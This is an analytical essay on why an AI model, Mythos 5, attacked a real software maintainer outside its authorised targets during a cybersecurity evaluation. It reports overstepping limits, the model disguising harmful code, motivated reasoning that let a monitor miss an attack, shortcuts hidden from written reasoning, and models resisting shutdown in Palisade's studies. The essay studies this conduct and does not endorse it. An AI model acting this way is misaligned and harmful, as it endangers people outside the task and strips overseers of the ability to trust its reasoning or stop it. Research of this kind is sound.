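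One of the 16 clarifications was that the maintainer lay outside the authorised targets, and another was that the attack would affect real people. Yet the summary, which Mythos 5 had originally written itself, still listed the attack among the next steps. The model therefore had both a plan and facts that counted against that plan, and it usually followed the plan unless directly ordered not to. This leaves a little room for the misreading explanation because, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, people normally state the limits of a task in the instructions and not in a summary. But a model that had only misunderstood the rules should have stopped after reading in the summary that the target was out of scope.

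Another clarification makes it harder to explain the attack as pursuit of the flag. Mythos 5 was told that nothing in the test network used the maintainer's software, so the attack couldn't lead to the flag. A model that cared only about the flag and accepted this information should have tried something else, but Mythos 5 continued. It may have discounted the clarification, and there is some evidence for that, since it increasingly said that the attack helped its task as the replay went on. In that case, the explanation requires biased reasoning both about who the victim was and about whether the attack would work. Momentum explains the result without that assumption.

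Anthropic's replays also suggest that it matters where in the transcript a replay starts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started from early points. That fell to 13 per cent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle or late part of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of cases, and in 5 per cent after Anthropic edited the transcript to show that the developers were real.

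AISI's replays belong with the second group because they began after Mythos 5 had taken its first steps against the maintainer. So the claim that "telling the model that its target was real made no difference" is true of an attack already under way but probably false of one that hadn't started. Anthropic suggested momentum as an explanation, but it edited the model's own reasoning in the early replays and information about the developers in the late ones, so the different edits could also explain the results. A fair test of momentum would insert the same sentence in the same place in both the early and late replays.

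### Answers to direct questions

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave copies of Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. With about four clarifications, the model began to answer correctly more often than not. It could therefore draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but it attacked when it continued the task instead.

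The experiment shows that the information was available and that the model could interpret it, but not that the attacking copy ever concluded it was attacking a real person. A separate copy answered the question, which the attacking copy never received.

The result also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In another experiment, they asked models to investigate the maintainer over several turns and then report. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while other models frequently concluded that the maintainer was real. Asking Mythos 5 in different ways can therefore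 produce different answers about what it "really believed".

In a further experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of 25 replays that contained all 16 clarifications. As the attack progressed, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether it was responding to new evidence, the researchers had a different model judge the results of its actions without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. In 18 of the 25 replays, this model found that the new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise. In six it found no evidence either way, and in one it found evidence for a link. By this model's judgement, Mythos 5's answers had moved in the opposite direction from most of the evidence.

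### Errors that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably used a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion depends partly on whether it would let the model carry on. Their main evidence is the quality of its arguments when they asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each occurred.

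In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an invented character, though many human programmers have such files. In 34 per cent it argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, though that was the actual year.

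All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as a sign of bias, since ordinary carelessness should produce errors in both directions. But the maintainer was real, which weakens the inference. Anyone defending a false answer will need bad arguments, whatever their motives, while a model that gives the true answer can use good ones. A model might also have learned from many simulated exercises to assume that everyone it meets in one is simulated. That habit would produce the same errors without any influence from the goal.

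A better test would separate motivated reasoning from a habit of saying "simulated" by using an exercise in which the model can proceed only if a person is real, but the evidence shows that the person is simulated. A model engaged in motivated reasoning would give bad arguments that the person is real, while a model acting from habit would go on saying "simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues didn't run this test, but two of their findings favour motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Its answers also changed as the attack went on, which a fixed habit wouldn't explain.

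### Did it think it was being tested?

This explanation covers two different beliefs, which can affect behaviour in opposite ways. A model that takes the internet for a simulation may conclude that an attack is harmless, while one that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave better than usual.

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, running each scenario two to five times for the main results. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, and the other four in 1 per cent or less. Only 2 per cent of the time did Mythos 5 consider in its reasoning whether the scenario was a test of its conduct. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for,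 it identified such a test in 45 per cent of cases. Mythos 5 could therefore suspect a test but seldom considered the possibility while working, so there is little reason to think that this suspicion drove the attacks.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a simulation much more often. Like every other model except GPT-6 Astra, it described the services it was using as real more often than as simulated, and it frequently did both in one transcript. A reader could build an innocent or an incriminating story from such a transcript by choosing which sentences to quote.

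The same difficulty affects explanations of good behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic says better training may be a cause, while AISI can't rule out that the models noticed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models suspected their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. Both explanations predict few attacks during tests, so repeating tests that the models recognise won't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ for cases where the models don't suspect a test.

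When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. This is less reassuring than the reasoning of the other models, which mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, and that record alone would suggest restraint.

### What remains of the six explanations

The replays are strong evidence that Mythos 5 did not continue because of a simple mistake, though a mistake may be part of why the attack began. Misreading has a similar problem as an explanation, although the faulty instructions probably contributed by blocking the intended route to the flag. In four incidents covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A mistaken belief is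 a more plausible explanation in those cases, because the model had been given a reason for it. AISI, by contrast, had not cut Mythos 5 off from the internet or told it not to go online.

Pursuit of the task, momentum and role remain as possible explanations. The first two may be the same tendency described in different words, and someone would have to test them separately to find out. The replays didn't test the role explanation, because every replay and scenario was a hacking competition that cast the model as an expert contestant. The role explanation would account rather well for why Mythos 5 answered responsibly when someone paused the exercise to ask a question, and attacked when the exercise resumed. Järviniemi and colleagues make the related suggestion that Mythos 5's safety training carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. Giving the model the same obstacles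 in an ordinary programming job would be one way to find out whether the competition matters.

Nobody has produced evidence that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer. It began with permitted methods, and it chose the maintainer as a target because it thought the software led to the flag. The effect on the maintainer would have been much the same whether the model was hostile or indifferent.

### The dispute about shutdown

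An earlier dispute was about the wording of instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, reported that several language models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down while they worked through maths problems. Some had done so despite instructions to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told them which took priority. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that it regarded the problems as its main job. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in two OpenAI models,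 o3 and o4-mini.

Palisade then tested more models and more wordings. Its paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reports that clearer and stronger instructions made a difference. But some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, in one case up to 97 per cent of the time. Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation for the three models that stopped resisting when the wording was clearer, but an incomplete one for the rest.

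Ambiguity doesn't explain why those other models resisted shutdown, but that doesn't establish that they were trying to preserve themselves. A model could resist because it persists with unfinished work, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, and shutdown would interrupt it. The two motives would lead to different behaviour when staying on no longer helps with any task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested something close to this by asking models to shut themselves down with no problems left to solve, and the models always obeyed.

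### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Suppose a manager hires a friend and tells colleagues that the friend speaks four languages. The languages may be an excellent reason to hire the friend, even if the manager would have done so without them. Philosophers distinguish the reasons that count in favour of an action from the reasons for which someone did it. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. In his view, the reason the person acted on is the one that caused the action.

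"The maintainer is simulated" would be a justifying reason for Mythos 5's attack if it were true. That this reason led the model to attack is a connecting claim, which the replays test directly. Järviniemi and colleagues removed the support for the reason piece by piece, and the attack rate didn't change. This suggests the reason had little influence, at least by then. It isn't conclusive, because an action can have two sufficient reasons. The manager might hire a friend both for the languages and for the friendship, and taking away either would leave the decision unchanged.

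Anthropic's early replays show that written reasoning can also affect what a model does. Adding a remark about harm to the earlier reasoning reduced attacks from 83 to 13 per cent, so Mythos 5's later actions depended on what that reasoning contained. But Anthropic supplied the remark, so the result does not show whether the reasons the model writes unaided are the ones that cause its actions.

Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. It works from the transcript, as investigators do, so its answer may be one more interpretation of the same text. People aren't always reliable about their own reasons either. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned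 the position. Descriptions generated from a model's activations could in principle provide a separate source of evidence, but the claims in them about what the model is doing are the hardest to check.

### What training does to written reasoning

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

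The model could score better under the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training doesn't distinguish between the two. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. So when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, how much that proves depends on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders often don't know. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lacked the information about training they would need to explain Mythos 5's behaviour confidently.

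Motivated reasoning could weaken the evidence even without such a penalty. Many developers use a monitor, often another language model, to search transcripts for signs of misconduct. The monitor could mistake a reason that justifies an action for the reason that moved the model to act. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate.

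It can even be unclear which model wrote a passage. Some of AISI's transcripts contained a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and between 15 and 45 per cent of these, depending on the model, included a refusal to continue. The original transcript of the incident also contained a refusal. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from a different model, the one that wrote the summaries. If so, they are not evidence that the model doing the reasoning had scruples and overcame them.

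### A warning from research on apes

In the 1970s several research teams tried to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and many people thought she had invented a name for it. She might equally have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences, but concluded from video recordings that Nim was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made.

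In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this episode with research on whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. They warned against three habits of the ape researchers: reading human traits into other creatures, relying on anecdotes, and working without a clear theory of what the evidence would have to show. A striking line from a model's reasoning can mislead as "water bird" did, particularly if someone found it by searching thousands of transcripts for such lines. It is easy to build a coherent story from quotations chosen to fit it.

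For Mythos 5, the warning applies most to the printed excerpts of reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues say they selected for clarity. Their main results are counts across many replays, compared between conditions, which is what Summerfield and colleagues would ask for. But "motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and it implies a motive that isn't identified by the counts. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive is most likely a drive to complete the assigned task, but they describe this as difficult to analyse.

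### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Few researchers think these problems make written reasoning worthless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the sceptics in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. Many of the experiments that had cast doubt on written reasoning gave a model a hint to the answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. But a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR gave models hints that they could use only by working through several steps, and the models almost always wrote the steps out. The writing is part of how a model does a hard task, so leaving it out would hurt the model's performance.

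The UK case supports METR's point. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the reasoning as hard to verify but say they could not have understood the incident without it. The reasoning showed that Mythos 5 was planning to disguise the harmful code, which we can recognise as misconduct without a theory of motive. It also distinguished models that held back because an attack would be wrong from those that held back because it would be difficult.

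Reasoning of this kind is better evidence about a model's plan than about its motive. Writing down the steps helps a model carry out a complicated plan, and investigators can compare those steps with what it then did. Writing down why it prefers one outcome to another doesn't help it in the same way. It may also leave out considerations that would count against the plan. In the replays of the incident, between 11 and 57 per cent of the transcripts in which a model attacked, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other transcripts don't show whether harm played no part in the decision or went unmentioned.
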